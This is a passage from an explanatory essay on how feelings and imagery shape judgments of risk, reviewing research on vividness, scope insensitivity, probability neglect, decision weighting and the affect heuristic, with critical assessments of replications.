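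The link between imagery and feeling is itself fairly well supported. Traczyk and colleagues also found that picturing bad consequences raised blood pressure, in a study of only 22 women. A brain-imaging study, *Visualizing risky situations induces a stronger neural response in brain areas*, found more activity in areas associated with both imagery and emotion when people pictured risky situations than when they pictured safe ones.

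### Do vivid messages change minds?

Vivid messages don't seem to be much more persuasive than dull ones, which suggests that images are less powerful than some writers suppose. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and judged the effect "weak if existent at all". Collins and colleagues suggested in 1988 that the effect was partly an illusion, because people in their experiments thought vivid messages were more persuasive, but those messages changed their attitudes no more than dull ones did. Frey and Eagly found in 1993 that vivid material could even make a message less persuasive, perhaps by distracting people from the argument.

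A later meta-analysis, Blondé and Girandola's *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (2016), found more support for vividness. It combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and measured effects in *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Vivid messages had an effect of 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on what people intended to do. Without outliers, these figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. An effect of 0.17 means that the average person who saw the vivid message was more persuaded than about 57 per cent of those who saw the dull one, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

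Results varied widely between experiments. The largest effect, 2.22, came from a Dutch study that compared a personal testimonial with statistics, while several other studies found effects below zero. Vividness changed attitudes less for unpleasant topics, such as HIV, than for pleasant ones, such as a product for sale. This counts against the idea that vivid images of danger are especially persuasive.

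Instructions to imagine something also have modest effects. Ceylan, Diehl and Wood (2023), in *From Mentally Doing to Actually Doing*, combined 237 effects from 40,705 respondents and found that imagining a pleasant act of consumption had a small positive effect on behaviour. The effect of imagining a disaster may be different.

These meta-analyses count against the idea that a graphic description reliably changes what people believe. They did not examine worry, so they do not bear on the link between images and feeling.

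### Why more deaths may not mean more worry

People can picture one drowned child, and perhaps a crowded street under water, but not a million separate deaths. If worry depends on images, it should grow much more slowly than the number of victims.

Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich tested a version of this idea in 2004. They asked people how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. When dots represented the pandas, people offered considerably more for four than for one. When photographs represented them, people offered about the same for each. Hsee and Rottenstreich concluded that people who calculate respond to quantity, while people who rely on feeling respond mainly to whether there is something to care about.

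In the best-known example of insensitivity to scale, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups in the early 1990s what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If the response to *N* victims is proportional to *N* to the power *b*, then *b* would be 1 for someone who valued every bird equally. A rise from $80 to $88 for a hundredfold increase in birds implies that *b* is only about 0.02.

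Few surveys give results this flat. The economist Richard Carson reviewed similar studies in 1997 and found that most detected higher offers for larger benefits, though the increases may not have been proportional. Willingness to pay is also an imperfect measure of feeling, because respondents may name a sum that seems a decent contribution to a good cause.

Mirta Galesic and Rocio Garcia-Retamero measured fear itself in *The Risks We Dread* (2012). Across nine experiments, people feared a risk that could kill 100 people more than one that could kill 10, but they did not fear a risk that could kill 1,000 any more than one that could kill 100. The prospect of many deaths at once seems to increase fear up to a point, after which further deaths add little. This also helps to reconcile insensitivity to scale with the psychometric finding that people dread catastrophic hazards.

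In a 2007 essay on genocide, Paul Slovic made the stronger claim that feeling may fade as the number of victims grows, which he calls psychic numbing. Part of his evidence was an experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic in which people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one hungry girl, but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Later research has given this finding little support. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of research on identified victims found an average correlation of only 0.05, and when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the 2007 experiment in 2023, they found no effect. There is therefore much better evidence that feeling rises too slowly with the number of victims than that it falls.

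Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, applied this research to global catastrophes in a 2008 chapter, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. He argued that nobody can feel a billion deaths as a billion times worse than one, and that human extinction seems to put people into a different way of thinking. He wrote that people who would never hurt a child may say that perhaps the human species does not deserve to survive. His argument goes well beyond what anyone has tested, since the experiments involved birds, pandas and at most a few thousand imagined deaths.

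A later study suggests that extinction stands out less than one might expect. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most saw a greater difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent than between 80 per cent and everyone. More people gave the opposite answer when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term future. But some participants may value future generations less than people alive now, which is a moral view and not a failure of imagination.

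### Catastrophes outside anyone's experience

People may also react weakly to a rare disaster because they have never lived through one. In experiments that Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev published in 2004, some people read the odds of two options, while others learned about them by pressing buttons and watching the results. One choice was between a sure 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of 32. The gamble was chosen by 48 per cent of those who read the odds and 20 per cent of those who pressed buttons.

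Small samples explain much of the difference. Participants typically pressed about 15 times in total, or about seven times per option. The chance of seeing no win in seven presses is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent, so nearly half of such samples would make the gamble look worthless. The difference between reading and experience has replicated well. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig found an average difference of about ten percentage points.

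Elke Weber applied these results to climate change in a 2006 paper whose title says that global warming "does not scare us (yet)". Most people had never lived through a climate disaster, and Weber argued that statistics do little to arouse the fear that living through one would. The experiments support only part of this argument. They measured choices between gambles, not worry, and people who read the odds tended to give rare events too *much* weight. Weber also needs the claim that descriptions arouse less feeling than events do to explain why people stay calm about a danger they have only read or heard about.

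Kunreuther and Pauly (2012) report in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* that before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in standard commercial policies at almost no extra charge. They kept doing so after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six people and cost insurers $725 million. Insurers in South Africa and Northern Ireland had already stopped covering terrorism in the 1970s after attacks there. The attacks of 11 September caused nearly $80 billion of damage, about half of it insured. By early 2002, 45 states allowed insurers to exclude terrorism, and firms that wanted cover often could not find it at a price they would pay.

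Kunreuther and Pauly think that insurers had treated the risk as zero because its probability fell below the level they considered worth their attention. They add, more charitably, that earlier losses from terrorism in the United States had been small and unconnected, and that no insurer has the resources to study every conceivable disaster. Some rise in prices after the attacks was reasonable, but a change from almost nothing to unaffordable within months suggests that at least one of the two prices was far from what the evidence supported. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) describes similar calm among chemical companies before the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India, which they had considered too improbable to think about. Neither case was picked at random, since writers choose examples in which the calm turned out to be wrong.

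A history without disasters is some evidence of safety, but often weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose the woman below the dam thinks the annual risk of failure is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The probability of fifty years without a failure is about 61 per cent at the higher risk and 99.5 per cent at the lower. The likelihood ratio is about 0.61, so her credence in the higher figure should fall only from 50 per cent to about 38 per cent, even though her worry may have disappeared.

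If she is calm only because she can't picture the valley under water, she would probably be just as calm at either level of risk. In that case, her calm is as poor a guide to how likely the dam is to fail as the alarm of a neighbour who has just watched a film about a flood.

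## How little worry changes when the probability changes

If worry comes from picturing the harm, news about the odds should change it only slightly, because the picture stays the same. An imagined flooded bedroom looks the same whether the chance of a flood is one in ten or one in a thousand. Loewenstein and colleagues note that someone who imagines winning a lottery pictures much the same scene whether the odds are one in 10,000 or one in 10 million, but a very different scene if the prize is $10 million rather than $10,000.

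In 2002 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this tendency "probability neglect". He argued that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad the outcome would be rather than how likely it is. He wrote that large differences in probability often do matter, but much less than standard theories of choice imply when people have strong feelings about the outcome. He also held that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities even when they feel little emotion, and that claim has better evidence behind it.

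The availability heuristic can make people misjudge a probability, which is different from neglecting it. Sunstein admits that it is often hard to tell which is driving a person's behaviour.

### Arousal and reported worry

The most direct evidence comes from experiments with electric shocks. Psychologists told volunteers the probability that a countdown would end in a painful shock, and measured their heart rate and skin conductance while they waited. Deane found in 1969 that people who expected stronger shocks were more aroused. Loewenstein and colleagues cite four papers in which the chance of a shock did not affect arousal unless it was zero (Snortum and Wilding, 1971; Monat, Averill and Lazarus, 1972; Bankhart and Elliott, 1974; Elliott, 1975). Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fear may respond to the possibility of harm rather than its probability.

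That is a broad conclusion to draw from these experiments. *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) reports that Elliott, for example, compared a 50 per cent chance of a shock with a certain one. Surprisingly, hearts beat no faster before the certain shock, but the result doesn't show whether people feel differently about one chance in a hundred and one in a million. There may also be exceptions. Seal's doctoral thesis on children under threat of shock, *Psychophysiological Correlates of Coping and Cognitive Styles in Children*, found that some measures of skin conductance fell over repeated trials, while another apparently rose with the probability of a shock. Arousal is also an unreliable guide to how worried people say they are, as the first section explained.

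The evidence on reported worry comes from Weber and Hsee's investment study. In 1998 they published only the prices that participants would pay, and Loewenstein and colleagues published the worry ratings three years later. The *F* statistic for the effect of probability, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from noise, was 4.64 for prices and 1.69 for worry. Taking square roots puts the effect on prices about 2.2 standard errors from zero and the effect on worry about 1.3. The difference between the two could easily be chance. The effect on prices was only just significant, despite more than 6,600 observations.

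There is little direct evidence about worry. Most research on probability neglect measures what people would pay or choose, and treats this as a sign of how they feel.

### A shock, a fine and a kiss

In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and to name the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Others imagined a chance of losing $20. The researchers gave different people different probabilities.

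| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid losing $20 | Median payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the probability rose from 1 to 99 per cent, the payment to avoid the loss rose eighteenfold, while the payment to avoid the shock rose by less than half. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports that a third group, who considered a certain shock, offered a median of $19.86 to avoid it. If avoiding a certain shock is worth about $20, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of one should be worth about 20 cents, but people offered 35 times as much. Avoiding a 99 per cent chance should be worth almost $20, but they offered half that. People who neglect probability can therefore do too little about a likely harm as well as too much about an unlikely one.

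Dread of waiting, if it is as bad at 1 per cent as at 99, could explain the $7 people would pay to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a shock, but it does not fit all the figures. If people would pay $6.87 to avoid the dread and $12.99 to avoid the shock itself, they would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance and $19.86 to avoid a certain shock, as Rottenstreich and Hsee found. They would also pay about $19.73 to avoid a 99 per cent chance, but the median was $10. The median nearly doubled between 99 per cent and certainty, which suggests either that people responded to the word "certain" or that the medians of separate groups were noisy.

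Rottenstreich and Hsee reported similar results for pleasant outcomes. Probability had less effect on how students valued a $500 coupon towards a dream trip to Paris and Rome than on how they valued a $500 discount on tuition. In another experiment, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. The share who preferred the kiss was 35 per cent when they imagined that they would certainly get what they chose, and 70 per cent when they imagined only a 1 per cent chance of getting it. Rottenstreich and Hsee's explanation was that the low probability greatly reduced the appeal of the money but hardly reduced the appeal of the kiss.

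The kiss experiment has failed to replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published findings with volunteers from 36 countries and territories, using protocols that other researchers had reviewed in advance. Among the 7,218 participants in its version of the kiss experiment, 47 per cent preferred the kiss at a 1 per cent chance and 51 per cent preferred it when it was certain. The difference was small (*d* = −0.08, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.13 to −0.03) and went the opposite way from the original, in which *d* was 0.74. The original result was also fragile. That study had 20 people in each group, so its percentages correspond to 14 people against 7. If just one of the 14 had taken the money, the difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

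Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock experiment. They tested a pleasant outcome, a film star's kiss, in a choice between two prizes, and the kiss may not excite people everywhere. Someone could therefore accept their result and still believe that fear of pain makes people insensitive to probability. But both original experiments come from the same paper and were supposed to illustrate the same effect, so the failure to replicate one is a reason to have less confidence in the other. In August 2026, FORRT's online atlas of replications listed only this one attempt in its entry for the 2001 paper, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*.

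Zeckhauser and Sunstein ran a variant of the shock experiment in which the answers could have consequences. They asked 70 Harvard Law School students for the lowest payment they would accept to risk a shock. If a student's figure was below a price the experimenters had set, the experiment would go ahead at the set price, so students had no reason to exaggerate. For a shock that day, the median demand was $50 whether the chance was 1 per cent or 100 per cent. The means were much higher, at $661 and $1,283, because a few students demanded very large sums. For a shock a year later, the medians were $50 and $100. None of these differences was statistically significant.

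*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011), the published version, makes a stronger claim in its abstract, that the price "did not vary" between a 1 and a 100 per cent chance. Only 12 students considered a shock that was certain to come that day, and 14 considered one that was certain to come a year later, so the experiment could easily have missed a twofold difference. But it is still good evidence that the students' prices did not rise anything like a hundredfold.

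### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein ran his own test with 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water, a question based on a real decision before the US Environmental Protection Agency. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000. Half the groups read only that the risk was of cancer, while the others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and would eat away at the internal organs. Zeckhauser and Sunstein later repeated the experiment with 67 Harvard students. The table gives the mean payments.

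| Risk removed | Chicago, plain | Chicago, vivid | Harvard, plain | Harvard, vivid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 | $132.95 | $59.21 | $211.67 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 | $241.30 | $241.25 | $250.00 |
| Larger risk ÷ smaller risk | 2.7 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 1.2 |

Students in Chicago would pay more to remove the larger risk, but far less than ten times as much. With the plain description, for example, they would pay at a rate of $71 million per cancer prevented for the smaller risk and $19 million for the larger. This part of the result was statistically significant.

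Sunstein also predicted that probability would matter less to students who read the vivid description. The ratios fit this prediction, but the interaction was not statistically significant. He calls the result "highly suggestive", which overstates the evidence. The tenfold increase in risk added $123 to the mean payment with the plain description and $108 with the vivid one, so the apparent effect of emotion depends largely on comparing ratios instead of dollar amounts.

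The interaction was significant at Harvard, where the vivid description almost eliminated the effect of probability. However, the groups had only 13 to 20 students each. Another possible explanation is that students had a rough limit on what they would spend on cleaner water. If the vivid description had already pushed their offers close to that limit, a larger risk could not raise them much further, however carefully the students had considered the odds. The mean payments for the larger risk were almost the same with both descriptions, as one would expect with such a limit.

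### Flattened weights or none at all

If people respond too little to probability, they may be giving it a distorted weight or no weight at all. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed distortion. They relied on cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman developed to describe how people choose between gambles. In this theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which depends on the probability but does not equal it. One common formula for the weight is

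w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here *p* is the stated probability and *w(p)* is the weight it receives. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how sensitive the weight is to probability, and δ (delta) raises or lowers all the weights. If both equal 1, the weight equals the probability. As γ falls towards zero, small probabilities receive too much weight and large ones too little, and the curve between them flattens. The table shows how the weight changes when a probability rises from 1 to 10 per cent, with δ kept at 1.

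| γ | Weight of a 1% chance | Weight of a 10% chance | Increase in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.177 | 4.6 times |
| 0.2 | 0.285 | 0.392 | 1.4 times |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | none |

When γ is zero, every probability between 0 and 1 gets the same weight, so the weight changes only when an outcome goes from impossible to possible or from possible to certain. This is close to the all-or-nothing fear that Loewenstein and colleagues inferred from the early shock studies.

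The formula can also describe the payments in the 2001 shock experiment. Suppose that people would pay $19.86 to avoid a shock that was sure to happen and $20 to avoid a sure loss of $20. Dividing the other payments by these amounts gives the loss a weight of 0.05 at a 1 per cent chance and 0.90 at a 99 per cent chance. The weights for the shock are 0.35 and 0.50. The values of γ that fit these weights are about 0.56 for the loss and 0.07 for the shock, with δ at about 0.7 for both. Two payments per outcome are too few to test the theory, but they show how flat the curve for the shock would have to be.

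The rival model, minimax, gives no weight to probability. Someone who follows it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a woman would pay 15 Swiss francs to avoid a fever and 20 to avoid diarrhoea, and must choose between drug A, which carries a 15 per cent chance of fever, and drug B, which carries a 10 per cent chance of diarrhoea. The expected loss is 2.25 francs with A and 2.00 with B, so she takes B if she minimises expected loss. If she follows minimax, she takes A, because she considers fever less bad than diarrhoea.

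But she would also take A if she used very flat weights. With γ at 0.2 and δ at 1, the weights are 0.41 and 0.39, and the weighted losses are 6.2 francs for A and 7.8 for B. The two models often lead to the same choice, so it is hard to tell which one a person is following.

The difference matters for helping people choose well. If a patient gives too much weight to a tiny chance of a side effect, a doctor might try to draw attention away from it. If the patient is ignoring probabilities, Pachur and colleagues recommend drawing attention to the figures instead, for instance with a grid of icons. The difference also affects what we can infer from a choice. Someone who consistently follows minimax would choose the same way at any odds, so their choice is no evidence of how likely they think the harm is.

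### Choosing between medicines

Pachur and colleagues tested whether the same person treats probability differently when an outcome arouses more feeling. In their first study, 40 students in Basel named the amounts they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, such as insomnia and memory loss. They then made 13 choices between drugs that each had some chance of a side effect, and the same 13 choices with each side effect replaced by losing the amount they had named. If the named amounts were accurate, the choices should have matched, but on average students reversed 46 per cent of them. They also rated the side effects as more upsetting than losing the equivalent money.

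The researchers then checked whether each student's choices fitted minimax or a comparison of expected values. For money, 60 per cent of students fitted expected value best and 5 per cent fitted minimax. For side effects, the figures were 30 and 45 per cent. In a third study, with 96 students, the share who fitted minimax rose more, from 21 per cent for money to 76 per cent for side effects. The second study found a similar change for pleasant outcomes. In it, 80 students chose between chances of winning hotel amenities such as a sea view. For those choices, the researchers replaced minimax with maximax, in which a person compares the best outcomes.

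In the third study, students had to click on boxes to reveal outcomes and probabilities, so the researchers could record what they looked at. In choices about money, students opened outcomes and probabilities equally often, about 5.5 times each per choice. In choices about side effects, they opened outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4.0 times. Pachur and colleagues present this as support for probability neglect, but the support is modest. The share of clicks on probabilities fell only from 50 to 47 per cent, and each choice had only four probability boxes, so students still clicked often enough to see them all. Most evidently looked at the probabilities, even if they then gave them little weight.

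Expected value was also a weak model to compare minimax with. When Pachur and colleagues pooled everyone's choices and compared minimax with the weighting formula instead, the two described the choices about side effects almost equally well. But γ had to fall to 0.001 to fit those choices, and at that value probability has almost no effect in the formula either. For hotel amenities, the weighting formula fitted clearly better than maximax, and γ was about the same as for money (0.62 against 0.60). The evidence that strong feeling reduces attention to probability is therefore better for unpleasant outcomes than for pleasant ones, which is consistent with the failure of the kiss experiment.

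In *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) gave 82 students 44 choices about money and 44 about side effects to see which model better described each person. The probabilities ranged from 0.3 to 98 per cent because the weighting formula is most sensitive to probability near the ends of the scale, while minimax ignores it. The average γ was 0.49 for money and 0.34 for side effects, and the average δ was 1.7 for money and 5.6 for side effects. On curves with these averages, raising a probability from 1 to 10 per cent multiplies its weight by about 2.4 for money and 1.3 for side effects. Even the increase for money is far below the tenfold increase expected if students took probabilities at face value.

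These figures come from the half of the students who saw the side effects without prices. When these students chose between sums of money, the weighting model best described 95 per cent of them and minimax best described none. When they chose between drugs, minimax best described 31 per cent and the weighting model 29 per cent, and neither model described the other 40 per cent better than coin-tossing would. Suter and colleagues conclude that strong feeling leads some people to ignore probability. They also tried a model that mixes a calculating process with an emotional one that responds only to outcomes. The emotional part got more weight for side effects than for money (0.44 against 0.20), but the mixture described people's choices no better than the two simpler models.

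The large unclassified group is a reason for caution. The researchers fitted the models using the prices students had named, although students had also rated how upsetting each side effect would be. People find it hard to put a price on a week of dizziness. If the prices were inaccurate, all the models would describe choices between drugs poorly, and some reversals would only reflect bad pricing. However, an earlier study by Pachur and Galesic asked for each price twice, and students who gave inconsistent prices did not show a larger gap between the two kinds of choice.

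### Numbers and things that are not numbers

Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov objected in 2010 that the experiments confuse the effect of emotion with that of arithmetic. People can easily multiply $20 by 1 per cent to get 20 cents, but to do the same with a shock they must first decide what the shock is worth. They may therefore respond more to probability when the outcome is a sum of money simply because it is already a number. In one experiment by McGraw and his colleagues, people who priced an item before valuing a lottery in which they might win it were as sensitive to the probability of winning as people who valued a lottery for money. However, the items were ordinary consumer goods and would not have aroused much feeling.

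Suter and colleagues tested the objection by showing half their students each side effect with its price beside it, for example "fever (15 Sfr)". The prices made no detectable difference to how often students chose the drug with the better expected value, and γ was almost unchanged at 0.35. Minimax best described the choices of 22.5 per cent of students with prices and 31 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. With about 40 students in each group, the test could have missed a moderate effect. Students could also have seen the prices and still thought only about the side effects.

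They also compared outcomes within each format, which avoids mixing numbers with words. Among monetary losses, γ was 0.42 for those that students found less upsetting and 0.23 for the more upsetting ones. The corresponding values for side effects were 0.29 and 0.22. This counts against the view that format explains everything. But the more upsetting monetary losses were also much larger, with a median of 200 francs against 15, so the size of the loss could explain the difference instead of the feeling it aroused.

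The objection is more damaging to the 2001 shock experiment. Rottenstreich and Hsee compared a sum of money with an experience that had no price attached, and they had no condition that would separate the effect of feeling from the effect of arithmetic.

### Why small probabilities are hard to judge

People respond weakly to differences between small probabilities even when the outcome is dull. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found in 2001 that people would pay the same average insurance premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million. They found much the same for risks of one in 650, one in 6,300 and one in 68,000.

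Worry changed so little partly because each participant considered only one risk. Most people don't know whether one in 100,000 is high or low for a given kind of harm, just as someone who knows nothing about diamonds can't tell whether half a carat is large. Hsee calls this a problem of evaluability. People find it easier to judge a figure when they can compare it with another. If evaluability were the whole explanation, people who saw several probabilities together would respond to them properly.

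People respond more to larger changes in probability, but not in proportion. In a 1985 survey by Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues, over 40 per cent of respondents would pay the same for reductions of very different sizes in the risk of death. In a later survey on serious road injuries, people would pay only 20 per cent more to cut the risk by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, although the reduction was three times as large. Sunstein suggests that people see both figures as "small" and don't distinguish further between them. Researchers have had some success in making responses more proportionate by using visual aids and scales that place a risk among more familiar ones.

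Some of this insensitivity may be reasonable, because a stated probability is only as reliable as its source. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a published estimate is badly wrong and the real risk is one in 1,000. The reader's overall probability of harm is then about 11 in a million if the published figure is one in a million, and about 10 in a million if it is one in 10 million. A tenfold difference in the estimate should therefore change the reader's own probability by only about 9 per cent. In most of these experiments, researchers do not ask whether participants believe the numbers, so some participants who seem to neglect probability may instead doubt the figures they were given.

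### Risks that people treat as zero

Insensitivity to small probabilities can lead to too little concern as well as too much. Gary McClelland and colleagues found in 1993 that people faced with an unlikely loss tended to split between those who would pay nothing or almost nothing for insurance and those who would pay far more than the expected loss. Sunstein interprets this as a threshold below which people consider themselves safe and stop thinking about the risk. Once the probability crosses that threshold, they consider themselves unsafe and respond strongly, although the probability may be only slightly higher.

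Averages hide this kind of split. Suppose ten people face a one in 1,000 chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $1. If five would pay nothing for insurance and five would pay $10, the mean of $5 describes none of them. Similarly, a population with moderate average worry about a catastrophe may consist of many people who never think about it and a smaller number who think about it a lot.

A person can sensibly ignore a tiny risk on one occasion, since attention is limited and there are many tiny risks. But the risk adds up over many occasions or many people. In one study, researchers told participants that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or one in 4 million, and 90 per cent said they would not wear a seat belt. Someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years makes about 40,000 trips, with a total risk of about 1 per cent. Sunstein makes a similar point about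 governments. A person can reasonably ignore a one in 500,000 risk, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 will be harmed.

Because people sort risks into safe and unsafe, they also value removing a risk more than reducing it. In a 1987 study by Kip Viscusi and Wesley Magat, people said they would pay considerably more to cut the risk of insect-spray poisoning from 5 in 10,000 to zero than to cut it from 15 to 5 in 10,000, although the second change prevents twice as many poisonings. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of Russian roulette, in which most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from the gun than to reduce the number from four to three, though each change lowers the chance of death by one in six.

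This helps explain why figures meant to reassure people often don't. An official who tells residents that their risk is one in a million instead of one in 10,000 is describing a risk 100 times lower, but is still not telling them that they are safe. John Weingart wrote in 2001 that, for someone predisposed to worry, "degrees of unlikeliness seem to provide no comfort" unless harm is absolutely impossible.

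### When people do use probabilities

People often fail to consider probability because nothing prompts them to. Robin Hogarth and Kunreuther found in 1995 that people deciding whether to buy a warranty did not think about the chance of a breakdown unless they had a figure for it. Without one, they talked about peace of mind and sleeping well at night. Other researchers found that people making hypothetical management decisions rarely asked for probabilities. In an interview study, one young participant rejected seat belts after hearing about a woman trapped in a sinking car, accepted them when thinking about ordinary crashes, and rejected them again when the interviewer returned to the woman.

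Sunstein expects people to consider probability more when they can see what they would lose by neglecting it. He cites an unpublished 2002 study by Matthew Harrington, in which frequent travellers were less willing than others to spend money and wait longer to reduce the small risk of an air disaster. Frequent travellers would bear the expense and delay on every trip, so they have more reason to ask whether extra security is worthwhile. They are also probably less afraid of flying, so the study is weak evidence that the expense and delay explain the difference.

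Markets provide another kind of evidence. Viscusi reviewed studies in which dangerous jobs paid higher wages and car prices reflected differences in the probability of serious harm. Sunstein accepts that car prices show attention to probability, but finds the wage evidence less conclusive where the risks are small. But a price can reflect a probability that most buyers ignore. If a minority of buyers compare crash statistics and refuse to overpay for a dangerous car, its price will fall for everyone, including people whose level of worry is the same for every car.

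## How feelings change judgments of risk and probability

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave people a probability and measured how much it affected them. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to estimate the probability themselves, and their feelings may affect the figure they choose. A person's estimate may therefore not be an independent check on her worry. Suppose the woman below the dam is very worried and puts the chance of failure this winter at 20 per cent, and that her worry and her estimate each have a likelihood ratio of 3 for an unsound dam. If the two are independent, together they multiply the odds by 9, and a neighbour who started at 1 per cent should go up to about 8 per cent. If she based her estimate on her worry, it adds no further evidence, and the neighbour should go up only to about 3 per cent.

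Most research on this question looks at how "risky" people rate something. Much less of it looks at probability judgments, and those results are weaker.

### The affect heuristic

People who use the affect heuristic judge how risky or beneficial something is by how they feel about it. The best-known evidence for this is a negative correlation between judged risk and judged benefit. People tend to rate vaccines and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk, and smoking and food additives as low in benefit and high in risk.

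Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that this correlation needs explaining because risk and benefit are separate. The benefit of roller blades, for example, is fun, while the risk is a collision with a car. The researchers expect the true correlation to be positive, since society would probably ban anything very dangerous that did little good. They offer no data for this assumption, and cigarettes are an obvious counterexample.

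Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that people who liked an activity tended to rate its risks as low and its benefits as high, while people who disliked it did the opposite. They and other researchers later proposed that people derive both ratings from a general feeling about the activity.

The negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit is easy to reproduce. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, had 575 young Swedish adults rate 64 activities. Across the activities, average risk and average benefit correlated at −0.85 when the same people gave both ratings, and at −0.86 when separate groups rated risk and benefit. The second figure counts against the idea that people simply adjust one answer to fit the other, because nobody in those groups gave both ratings.

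The negative correlation between ratings of risk and benefit is not good evidence that feelings are responsible, because some activities really are both more dangerous and less useful than others. The list ran from taking ecstasy and shoplifting to reading and drinking water. In a second study, 41 students rated ecstasy 6.28 out of 7 for risk and 1.65 for benefit, and rated reading 1.42 for risk and 6.10 for benefit. A person who felt nothing about either could give much the same answers. Among recreational activities in the first study, such as watching television and playing chess, the correlation was only −0.35.

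Skagerlund and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each of the 41 students and used it to measure how much that student relied on feeling. The negative link was weaker in students who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. The weaker link in these students is what one would expect if the link comes from a quick reaction that some people stop to question. But the correlation between the measure of reliance on feeling and test scores was only 0.32 after the researchers controlled for intelligence, and it barely reached statistical significance in a small sample that took many other tests.

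### Hurried ratings and one-sided texts

Finucane and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that deliberate weighing explains the negative link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. People asked how risky something is might weigh its dangers against its benefits and report the net result. Hurrying them should weaken the link if they do this, because they would have less time for weighing, but strengthen it if they consult a feeling instead.

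In the first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, such as chemical plants and bicycles, for their risk and benefit to Australian society. For 28 of the students, a clock on the screen counted down 5.2 seconds for each item, and then the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit across students. A negative correlation means that students who thought an item riskier tended to think it less beneficial. The average over the 23 items was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. The difference was largest for alcoholic drinks, at −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. For nuclear power the correlations were −0.30 and −0.07, so without time pressure, students who thought it riskier were only slightly less likely to think it beneficial.

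The difference is less certain than these averages suggest. All 23 correlations come from the same students, so a few unusual people could have shifted many of them. When the researchers calculated a correlation for each student, the averages were −0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without. They report a *p*-value of 0.05 for this difference, using a one-sided test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.11. The time pressure was also mild. Hurried students took about 4.4 seconds per risk rating, compared with about 5.5 for the others.

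In the second experiment, just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. Each student read only that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high, or that the benefits were low. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described the industry's safety record and the federal regulators stationed at every plant, but did not mention its benefits.

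People don't seem to judge a technology's risk and benefits separately, since a text about one can also change their rating of the other. After students read that the risk of nuclear power was low, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, changes in the rating that the text addressed correlated at −0.75 with changes in the other rating.

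That correlation is between group averages, and individual students were much less consistent. The texts moved the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45 per cent of cases, stayed the same in 31 per cent and moved the opposite way in 23 per cent.

### The replication

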